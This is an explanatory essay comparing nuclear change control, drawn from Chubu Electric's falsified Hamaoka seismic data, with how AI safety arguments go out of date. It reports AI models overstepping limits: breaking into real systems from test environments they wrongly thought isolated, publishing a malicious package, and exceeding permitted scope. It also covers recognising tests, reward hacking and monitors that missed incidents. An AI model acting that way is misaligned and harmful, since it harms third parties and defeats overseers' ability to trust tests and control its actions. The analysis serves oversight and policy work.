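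Chubu informed the NRA on 18 December, and the NRA suspended its review that month. The company disclosed the matter publicly on 5 January 2026. Two days later the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, called it "a fabrication of screening data", in the words of Jiji Press' *Japan NRA Blasts Chubu Electric over N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026). The term fits Method 2 better than Method 1, because the set of 20 waves was a false record of how Chubu had made its choice, even though each wave was a genuine result.

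The NRA's inspectors then found that Chubu had collected and rewritten data after the meetings began, affecting 69 of the 225 assessments. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) adds that the company had asked a contractor to select favourable results from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases nearly 30,000.

### The committee's findings and the withdrawal

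On 14 September 2026, Chubu published the report by the committee of outside lawyers. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reported that the committee found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of the 225 assessments. Xinhua's *报告证实日本核电站地震评估造假* (2026) reported that the committee had too little material to judge the other 17. The 208 must include at least 23 of the 40 matched cases, so the committee evidently counted practices beyond the two methods Chubu had described in March.

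The committee found that executives had reprimanded staff over delays in the review from 2017 onwards, and that this gave staff a reason to withhold anything the NRA might question. It did not find that executives had ordered the manipulation. Some employees believed that the plant was safe and that it was right to remove obstacles to its restart. The committee called this a "unique theory of justification" and wanted measures against it to be central to Chubu's reforms. It also blamed the lack of any mechanism for independently checking the results, according to am730's *為申請重啟機組竄改數據 日本濱岡核電廠營運商社長及會長引咎辭職*.

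On the day it released the report, Chubu announced it would withdraw its applications for both reactors. Katsuno, by then chairman, and Kingo Hayashi, the president, resigned at the end of the month. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2* (2026) reported that Hayashi said the company would apply again after reforming itself.

Japan's industry ministry ordered Chubu to improve its operations on 6 November, and the company submitted its plan on 26 November. The plan includes stronger compliance and internal whistleblowing, and Chubu penalised 13 people, according to CNA's *Chubu Electric penalises 13 people over Hamaoka seismic data misconduct*. The plan also found that, in several recent scandals, the company had put consistency with existing plans ahead of correcting errors that someone had discovered, as Jiji Press' *中部電、勝野氏ら元役員７人処分＝外部監視強化、「解体的再構築」へ*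 reported. The same habit can keep a superseded assumption in a safety case after someone has noticed it.

### What could have exposed the selection earlier

#### Raw files and run logs

The NRA learned more in the month after it requested the contractor's reports than in the previous five months of meetings. If it had requested them during the original review, it could have discovered Method 1 years earlier. A run log, which lists every calculation with its date and random numbers, would have been even more useful, because a log listing 2,000 waves would contradict a claim that the company computed only 20.

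But a company can leave things out of its records. The contractor's reports omitted the waves that staff had rejected under Method 1, and Chubu had given some instructions by email or in meetings instead of in written specifications. The rewritten data also show the danger of leaving the only copy with the company under investigation. A contractor could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each file on the day of the run. This short code changes if anyone alters the file, so it would expose later rewriting, but not trial runs on an unlogged computer.

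Reviewers also need to know which documents to compare. After the scandal broke, Chubu searched about 44,000 pages of its Unit 4 review documents and 78,000 pages of supporting evidence for similar cases. By March it had found none, but it had not yet examined the ground-motion assessments themselves. It acknowledged that searching technical documents cannot uncover misconduct that isn't visible in them.

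#### A selection rule fixed in advance

Chubu's rule determined which of the 20 waves to use, but it didn't stop staff from computing another set of 20. A stricter rule would fix the number of waves and the random numbers before the first run. The regulator could supply the random numbers after the company had submitted its fault model, so that neither side could predict the result.

A company can have good reasons to repeat a calculation. The NRA, for example, required new runs when it asked for a shallower earthquake zone. But each revision gives staff another chance to adjust something after seeing the results, so the rule has to cover revisions too. Matched cases would need an exception written down beforehand. Even with these provisions, a company could still change the result by choosing a milder fault model, because fixing the random numbers doesn't restrict that choice.

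#### Recomputation by the regulator

Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data and how Chubu had produced them. The criticism is fair, particularly since the NRA had already complained in 2018 about missing evidence.

To detect the selection, the NRA would have needed to rerun the calculations with its own random numbers. Using Chubu's would have reproduced the same 20 waves and confirmed the result. In the example, a fresh set of 20 would average about 1,100 gal, which would cast doubt on the submitted average of 901 gal. Method 1 is harder to detect because about one in 160 unselected sets would average 1,044 gal or less by chance. A regulator that recomputed ten assessments and found a similar shortfall in all of them could rule out chance.

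Recomputation takes staff and computing time, and the regulator needs the complete fault model. A separate model, like Brookhaven's at Diablo Canyon, could also reveal errors in the company's model, but building one takes much more work than rerunning an existing one.

#### Protected reporting

Employees knew about the problem at least six and a half years before the NRA received its tip. Chubu's internal channels failed even though people raised the issue repeatedly. Their reports went to a company whose managers wanted the reactors restarted. Employees therefore need a legally protected way to reach the regulator directly. In the United States, section 50.7 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations prohibits nuclear licensees and their contractors from punishing employees for raising safety concerns with the NRC.

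Whistleblower protection helps only if someone knows about the misconduct and is willing to report it. Employees who believe they are doing the right thing have no reason to report anything. Staff may also fear informal retaliation that is hard to prove, such as a stalled career.

A regulator that receives a tip also has to secure the original records before it questions the company. The NRA first met with Chubu to ask for an explanation and requested the original documents five months later. Chubu rewrote data after the meetings began. It would have had less opportunity to do so if the NRA had secured the contractor's files before the first meeting.

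#### A duty to give complete and accurate information

Section 50.9 of the same American regulations requires the information that applicants and licensees give the NRC, and the records the rules require them to keep, to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The completeness requirement matters for selected data because a company could otherwise argue that each of the 20 waves was genuine. Under such a rule, Chubu's description of its selection method would have been inaccurate, and its silence about the other waves would have made the submission incomplete. The NRC would not have to prove that the final earthquake estimate was too low.

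What counts as "material" can be disputed, as it was with PG&E's false statement about the drafts. Section 50.9 also requires licensees to notify the NRC of information they have identified as significant for public safety, but a company that avoids analysing an awkward result may never identify it as such.

A legal duty also doesn't detect anything by itself. On 14 January 2026, the NRA used its statutory power to demand a full account in its order *核原料物質、核燃料物質及び原子炉の規制に関する法律第６７条第１項の規定に基づく報告の徴収について* (Nuclear Regulation Authority, 2026). By then the tip was 11 months old and Chubu had already confessed. The duty is most useful earlier, when an employee who objects to a misleading document can tell a manager that submitting it would break the law.

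## How safety arguments for advanced AI go out of date

Chubu's staff misled their regulator about how they had chosen their data, but even an AI developer that publishes an honest safety argument can find a few months later that it describes a system nobody uses any more. Developers retrain their models, connect them to new tools and offer them to new customers within weeks. Each change can remove something the argument relied on, so the argument gradually loses validity unless someone revises it.

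### What the argument takes as fixed

An AI safety argument usually combines test results with a description of the safeguards. It depends on at least six premises, and a later change can undermine any of them.

| The argument assumes that | A later change | What loses support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the model is the version the developer tested | Further training makes it better at writing attack code. | A low score on a test of cyberattack skills |
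| its tools and surrounding software are the same | The developer gives it a web browser, or more time to work. | Claims about what it cannot do or cannot reach |
| the safeguards work and cover everyone | The company adds a group of users whose conversations bypass a filter. | The claim that the filter stops dangerous answers |
| the users and uses are the same | A tool for the developer's own staff goes on public sale. | Claims that rely on supervision by the staff |
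| the threat model (the list of ways harm could come about) is complete | Someone finds a new route to harm. | The claim that the developer has dealt with every serious risk |
| the tests measure what they should | The model learns to tell a test from real use. | Good behaviour in tests as evidence of good behaviour elsewhere |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deals with new versions by stating which models a safety argument covers. In its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic claimed that the report applied to future models within a specified scope, according to the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety claims. A later argument, about AI automating research, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated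 R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

A scope like this saves the developer from writing a new argument for every minor version, but it only works if the models can be ranked. By July 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased model, Model 2, that it judged slightly more capable than its Claude Mythos 5 overall but less capable in some areas. An overall ranking doesn't show which older test results still apply to such a model.

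Changes in tools are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as only a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. Better software around the model or better prompting can bring out more. A failed test therefore shows only that the model failed with the tools, instructions and computing time it had that day.

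A safeguard can have gaps from the start. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. The filters had never covered those conversations, so the gap was an original error rather than decay.

One argument can contain many such premises. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misalignment, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend and would not want, rests on eight main claims. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, that safeguards would probably prevent most of the resulting harm, and that the threat model is sufficient.

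One supporting claim relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models. This evidence weakens as new models differ more from old ones, much as Boeing's assumption about crew response weakened when it added MCAS. Another claim relies on how Anthropic trained the models. In April 2026 the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it reviewed them. More than 10% of the environments had faults, such as broken tasks or ways for a model to earn a reward without doing the work, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*.

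### A model that gains internet access

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that sorts invoices in a sealed environment. The company's safety argument includes three claims about the agent. Six months later, the product team lets the agent search the web to look up suppliers.

| Claim | Evidence on file | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. | It solved 3 of 50 attack exercises, and the company's limit is 10. | False. With published attack code to copy from, it solves 14. |
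| It cannot damage anyone else's systems. | The sealed environment blocks every route out. | False. |
| It refuses to help make biological weapons. | It refused all 500 test requests from users. | Still true, but nobody has tested instructions hidden in a web page. |

The third claim is like Support B, the pipe support that was strong enough for the new earthquake but had only an outdated calculation on file. The company can repair that part of the argument with new tests, but for the other two claims it has to restrict the agent or add safeguards.

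This example shows how much the argument depended on the sealed environment. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful outside its task once in every 100,000 jobs, and customers give it 2 million jobs a month. That makes 20 attempts a month, all of which the sealed environment stopped. Internet access doesn't make the agent more inclined to do harm, but it leaves only a monitor to stop the attempts. If the monitor catches 90% of them, two a month succeed.

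The company's tests couldn't have revealed the problem. If it ran 300 test jobs and saw no harmful attempt, the 95% upper bound on the rate of attempts is about 1%, or as many as 20,000 a month. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take roughly 300,000 runs with no harmful attempt. Nearly all the safety came from the missing connection, although the 300 tests looked like a second line of evidence.

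The 90% figure may also be out of date if the company measured it in the sealed environment. The change is hard to spot in the records because the model's version number hasn't changed, so an engineer who searched the safety argument for outdated version numbers would find nothing to revise.

### Which changes require a new assessment

As a useful precaution against this problem, OpenAI's framework has the company record why it accepts a model's risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning may no longer hold. For the invoice agent, one entry would read "valid only without internet access", like a note on a pipe support's calculation giving the highest load for which the calculation is valid.

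For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its published model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risks. It gives three examples:

- Further training materially changes what the model can do.
- The model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's systems, materially increases risk.
- A serious incident occurs.

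OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The first exception refers only to capabilities, so a model with new users and weaker safeguards could pass the six-month check without an updated report. OpenAI would then have to catch the change through the general rule. It may also run lighter tests when it updates a model or suspects that the risk has changed.

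The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily, uses the same "materially undermined" standard. Its examples are broader than OpenAI's and include access to additional tools, more computing power while the model is working, near misses, and developments that undermine the validity of earlier tests. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market.

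California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, focuses on releases. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide that a model is substantially modified. They must also review those frameworks at least once a year and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

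OpenAI added another kind of trigger in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which introduced safety cases. The company now reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Anthropic relies mainly on a schedule. Its scaling policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, according to thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which also points out that the company can change the policy at any time.

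Applied to the invoice agent, these rules give different answers.

| Rule | Does internet access trigger a new assessment? |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's framework | Yes, if OpenAI judges that the new integration materially increases risk |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the change is material, and before customers get it |
| SB 53 | Unclear. The model is the same, and the developer defines "substantially modified" |
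| OpenAI's stage reviews | Only if the agent gains access as it moves to the next stage |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The next scheduled report should cover it |

The Code comes closest to addressing the problem because it explicitly mentions tools. But nearly all the rules rely on the developer to judge whether a change is material before it has done the assessment. A product team that regards web search as a convenience may never ask the safety staff whether adding it is a material change.

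The final decision usually stays inside the company as well. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* for the most serious risks, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The rules can go out of date too. In August 2026, less than three months after publishing its governance framework, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had reached external systems during a cybersecurity test.

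### The test environments that were not isolated

Anthropic regularly tests how well its models can carry out cyberattacks. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve hidden data. The company runs these tests without some of its usual safeguards to measure what the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is contained.

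Irregular, an outside company, supplied some of the environments. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were connected to the internet, and neither company knew.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cyber tests that day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

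| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a company that had the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
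| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, decided wrongly that it was a replica, and later stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had studied this case only briefly by September |

The isolation premise was probably wrong from the beginning. It supported both the claim that the tests could not hurt anyone and the claim that a model attacking a target was only doing an exercise. The safety documents agreed with each other, so reading them more carefully wouldn't have exposed the mistake. To find it, someone had to try to reach the internet from inside the environment or read the network logs.

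Anthropic also soon revised its first explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed the targets were simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged by the research model's decision to stop. In September, after a fuller study, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' statements about their beliefs.

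The later study used resampling, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed the evidence it saw, and checked whether it acted differently. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It found no sign that they had other goals or had tried to hide what they did.

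The false premise also affected a safeguard. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents, including one that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards. This monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The company's new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught these behaviours reliably.

Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope, but it has since added one. After the incidents, Anthropic changed its security as well as its training, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). ITmedia reports that outside testers must now verify the isolation before they start, state the network's boundaries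 in the instructions, and monitor traffic in real time.

Isolation would not solve everything. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for its own exercise and relied on the model to stay within the permitted scope. The model went beyond that scope in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

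### Models that recognise a test

Evidence from tests also weakens when models can detect testing, because a model may behave differently if it infers that nothing is at stake or that someone is grading it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the model in November 2026, reports more signs of such awareness. The model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests.

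Equal scores do not provide equal evidence if one model recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r in real use and in tests it takes for real use, and never misbehaves in a test it recognises. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, they will show a rate of

(1 − a) × r

Suppose an older and a newer model each misbehave in 1% of tests, and only in tests they don't recognise as tests. The older model recognises half of the tests, so its real rate of misbehaviour is 1% / 0.5, or 2%. The newer one recognises all but 20%, so its real rate is 1% / 0.2, or 5%. An engineer who compared only the test scores would miss this increase.

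The same correction applies when no test shows misbehaviour. After 300 such tests, the upper bound on the misbehaviour rate rises from about 1% to about 5% if the model recognises 80% of the tests. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound. Nobody knows the recognised fraction, a, precisely, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look safer. In Anthropic's cyber exercises, models that believed they were in a simulation kept attacking, perhaps because they thought no one could get hurt. Anthropic later rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario and ran newer models in it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5 in a similar exercise. Whenever the newer models did harm, they had first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated,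 so the 30% figure might overstate how often they would do harm on the real internet.

When the UK institute replayed its own incident, newer Claude models attacked less often, and their output more often described the situation as a test. The drop in attacks could come from better training, recognition of the test, or both. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its rate of attack, which suggests that a model's stated beliefs about its situation poorly predict its behaviour.

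Developers often look for awareness in the model's written reasoning, which works only while that reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Training can weaken this connection. If graders reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write it without behaving any better. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August risk report disclosed that Anthropic had exposed models' reasoning to this kind of pressure. A safety argument that assumes the reasoning is faithful has to be checked against how the developer trained that model.

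Even ordinary choices in a test can change its result. Scores may depend on whether questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers, and a model that handles a first message well may give in by the fifth. Anthropic made these points in November 2026 and concluded that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

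### METR's review of the August risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. The new rating covered its models as of 15 July 2026.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

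The reviewers accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not most of the argument for it. In METR's view, the conclusion depended mostly on the limits on what the models could do, although the eight claims also cover what the models are inclined to do and what the safeguards would stop, and so look like several independent supports.

METR saw the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the monitoring, even if every published sentence was true.

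METR described its review as relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, without the company's underlying records. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to their models, and Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it.

Anthropic did neither. It sent comments, and METR made minor wording changes and clarified some points without altering its conclusions. By then Anthropic had announced wider access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected later reviews to have different terms.

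A second METR team had much better access. Over about 11 weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised that threshold since its previous risk report, so any comparison of the two reports has to account for changes in both the threshold and the models.

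Anthropic could redact non-public information from this review, but METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Outsiders can't check that material, but they at least know where it was removed.

Reviews need updating too. Anthropic revised an earlier report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, between 11 February and 3 March 2026. METR (2026) published a review of each version, explained how they differed, and promised another review if later changes to the public report materially affected its opinion.

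### How long a conclusion based on limited capabilities lasts

An argument from limited capabilities is the claim that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This argument is useful because nobody has to know the model's motives, but it depends on limits that developers are working to remove.

Suppose a developer measures capability by the length of the tasks that its models can complete, and the safety argument holds until that length has grown by a factor M. If the length doubles every d months, the argument lasts for

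t = d × log₂ M months

A safety argument with an eightfold margin lasts 18 months if the doubling time is six months. If progress becomes twice as fast, the doubling time falls to three months and the argument lasts nine months.

Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR estimates Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR thinks AI's own contribution explains much of the acceleration. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. But a developer that scheduled its next assessment based on the earlier pace could still do it too late.

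Assuming a steady doubling time may also be too optimistic. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that capabilities or tendencies change suddenly as models grow, and then most of the margin could disappear with one new model. If the methods for measuring risk would miss an increase, as METR fears, the developer doesn't know how large M is and may get no warning when the argument stops holding.

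Review takes up part of the time before a safety argument goes out of date. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after the date the risk report covered, and by then Anthropic already had Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If a developer has a nine-month margin and the report and its review take three months, it has six months left to build and test safeguards that can replace the protection its models' limitations used to provide.

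## How nuclear licensing compares with AI safety argumentation

A nuclear operator has to convince a regulator that its plant is safe before starting it, while an AI developer usually decides for itself whether its safety argument is good enough.

| | Nuclear licensing | Safety arguments for advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Operating without a licence is illegal, and the licence depends on the safety documents. | Developers need no licence. California and the EU require the largest ones to assess severe risks and report on them. |
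| Agreed design basis | The regulator accepts specified conditions, such as an earthquake, that the plant must withstand. | Each developer defines its own levels of risk. |
| Threshold for reassessment | Eight written criteria in the US. British licensees write their own procedures, which ONR inspects. | Usually a "material" change, in the developer's judgement |
| Record of versions | Operators must keep the safety documents current. ONR also expects them to archive old versions. | Developers date their reports. OpenAI also logs material changes to its framework. |
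| Independence of reviewers | Government staff review the case and can require an outside check. | Most outside reviewers work at the developer's invitation. |
| Duty to report | Information given to the NRC must be complete and accurate. | California requires reports of certain critical safety incidents. |
| Power to stop operation | The regulator can suspend the licence. | Mostly the developer's. The European Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market. |

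The other nuclear rules get much of their force from the regulator's power to stop operation. PG&E accepted years of outside checking at Diablo Canyon because it could not run the plant without the NRC's permission. An AI developer that disagrees with a reviewer can publish a reply and proceed. Under its governance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but the company sets those levels and judges whether a model exceeds them. The European Commission's power applies to models already on the market, so a developer doesn't need its approval before release.

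The thresholds differ because the American nuclear criteria are sometimes numerical. Under the NRC's dose rule, a licensee may use up a tenth of the remaining margin without approval. The invoice-sorting agent in the earlier example solved 3 of 50 attack exercises, and its developer's limit was 10. The same rule would allow an increase of 0.7 exercises, or 1.4 percentage points, so a single extra success would send the agent back for review. But chance would often move the score by one or two exercises. The developer would need about 2,250 exercises to bring the standard error down to half a percentage point. An AI developer could therefore adopt a numerical threshold, but only with much larger tests or a looser limit.

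OpenAI's version log covers changes to its framework, and the company publishes material ones within 30 days, with its reasons. The log does not cover changes such as adding a tool or removing a filter, which can make a safety claim about a particular model out of date even when the framework stays the same.

### Studies that compare AI with nuclear regulation

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Much of this literature concerns weapons, arms treaties and the IAEA. Some newer studies examine domestic safety regulation, and Hatz finds these quite optimistic. Several recommend a single outside regulator. Another proposal is "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset limits.

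Critics of the analogy object that AI is software with countless uses, that it develops quickly, that private companies lead the work and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a policy would not transfer, because we can also learn from why it would fail.

Some of these differences matter more for treaties than for change control. For example, an inspector who reads a cooperative developer's records doesn't have to find hidden computer chips in another country. The range of uses is a bigger problem for change control. Engineers can list most of the conditions a power plant will face because it does one job at one site, but customers keep finding new uses for an AI model.

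*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) avoids part of the criticism by comparing AI with civilian nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons, which it calls the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. Some nuclear rules would not be worth copying, though. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry, which leaves operators with less to lose from the worst accidents.

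*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends a licensing system for the most capable models and cites the NRC as one example. Developers would have to present a safety case before development began, when they would have little evidence because the model could not yet be tested. ONR accepts limited evidence for early nuclear designs, but only as a first stage, and an AI licence would need later stages too.

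Some people who want to use AI inside nuclear plants are more sceptical. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) found only limited work on safety cases for AI in high-hazard industries, and the two examples it cites concern hypothetical systems. It predicts that traditional safety cases will struggle to provide the certainty that nuclear uses require. Most AI products don't need that much certainty, but a claim that a model could not contribute to a catastrophe arguably does.

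### The argument for nuclear-style change control

The argument for applying nuclear-style change control to AI has four premises:

1. AI systems change after their developers have assessed them.
2. These changes can remove the support for safety claims.
3. Nobody can rely on developers to notice when this happens.
4. Recorded dependencies and outside checks would catch enough of the missed cases to justify their cost.

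Developers do change their systems after assessment. The main complication is models that anyone can download. The original files stay the same, but other people can retrain the model or connect it to new tools, and the developer's change control can't cover those versions.

A change can also remove support for a claim, as internet access did for the invoice agent. It is less clear how often this happens. If nearly every change is harmless, most checks will find nothing.

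The evidence that developers miss such problems is mixed. The gap in Anthropic's filters lasted almost a year, and the company didn't know that some of its test environments were connected to the internet. But it found the resulting incidents in its own records. These cases can't show how often developers miss problems, because they don't include the problems nobody has found. The argument needs only the weaker premise that developers miss some changes and outsiders can't tell which, and the evidence supports that.

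The claim about cost is the hardest to establish. Suppose a developer makes n changes a year. A fraction p of them undermine a safety claim, the developer misses a fraction m of those, and the new system catches a fraction c of the missed ones. The number caught each year is

n × p × m × c

With 200 changes, p = 0.05, m = 0.4 and c = 0.75, the system catches three stale claims a year. If it costs $3 million a year, that is $1 million per claim caught. OpenAI's framework covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The system would pay for itself if one in 1,000 of the stale claims it caught would otherwise have led to a billion-dollar loss.

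Nobody has measured c for AI. Kelly and McDermid argued that safety cases are hard to maintain mainly because engineers lack a systematic way to trace a change through an argument, which suggests that better records would help. Records helped at Diablo Canyon, where the verifiers could compare the date on a spectrum with the current list. But a record of Anthropic's assumptions would only have repeated the company's mistaken belief that the test environments were isolated. The premise is therefore plausible if the outside checkers examine the system as well as its documents, but doubtful if they only read the documents.

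### Objections and replies

#### No agreed design-basis earthquake

Engineers on a nuclear project all design for the same specified earthquake, but AI has no agreed equivalent. Feakins and colleagues consider setting safety requirements one of the most significant challenges for AI safety cases, because other industries derive their requirements from established regulations and standards. Even the definition of a catastrophe varies. Clymer and colleagues, whose definition of a safety case many AI researchers use, put the threshold at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while OpenAI's threshold for deaths is just over 50.

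Nuclear design bases are also choices, and people dispute them. PG&E and the NRC disagreed for decades about the official status of the Hosgri earthquake, yet the company reanalysed and strengthened the plant for it. Change control needs a written reference point so that people can tell when something has departed from it.

OpenAI's risk tiers could set the limits of a safety argument about cyberattacks. A second-tier model can, for example, automate a complete attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A third-tier model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A developer could limit its safety argument to models up to the second tier and reopen it on any evidence of third-tier ability.

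This reply works less well for loss of control, where OpenAI describes most of its tiers as exploratory. A geological fault doesn't respond when engineers strengthen a building, but human attackers look for whatever the safeguards have missed, and a misaligned model might do the same. No definition removes this difference, so a design basis for AI would also need regular revision even if the model never changed.

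#### Failures that nobody can calculate

An engineer can calculate the force on a pipe from its weight and acceleration, but no comparable formula gives the probability that an AI model will deceive its users. Feakins and colleagues doubt that formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets a specification, can handle large general-purpose neural networks. The vast majority of the AI safety arguments they studied are qualitative.

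Change control can still work without such a formula, because its first step is to identify which claims a change affects. An engineer could tell that the invoice agent's claims needed review just by knowing that they assumed a sealed environment. Nuclear safety cases also cover things that are hard to calculate, such as how operators behave under stress, and ONR often finds the evidence on them weak.

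Change control takes more work without a formula. An engineer can redo the calculation for a pipe support in an afternoon, and can see at once from a known margin that some changes are harmless. An AI developer usually has to repeat its tests, and the model may be able to distinguish them from normal use. ONR tells its inspectors to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". An AI developer that followed this rule without reliable margins would have to retest after a large share of changes, most of which would turn out not to matter.

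#### Models that change in weeks

If a developer makes an important change every three weeks, it will have made four more by the time a review as quick as METR's comes out.

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem, and section 50.59 lets operators make most changes without waiting for approval. An AI developer and its reviewers could likewise agree on a range within which the system may change. The invoice agent, for instance, might stay within its range as long as it had no internet access, served the same customers and scored below a set limit on automatic tests. Only a change outside that range would need a full review. ONR also expects a safety case to state how long it is valid, and some nuclear cases cover only a short-term modification. An AI case could expire after three months unless someone renewed it.

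The developer would still decide which changes stayed within the range, so outside reviewers should also check a sample of those it classed as minor. The developer also partly controls the pace of change. Writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026) argues in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress. A developer that accepts this can't use its release schedule as a reason to skip the review.

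### What *Clear, Compelling Arguments* adds

Feakins and colleagues think AI developers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. Developers justify using safety cases by citing the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers lose this justification if they leave out the techniques those industries use.

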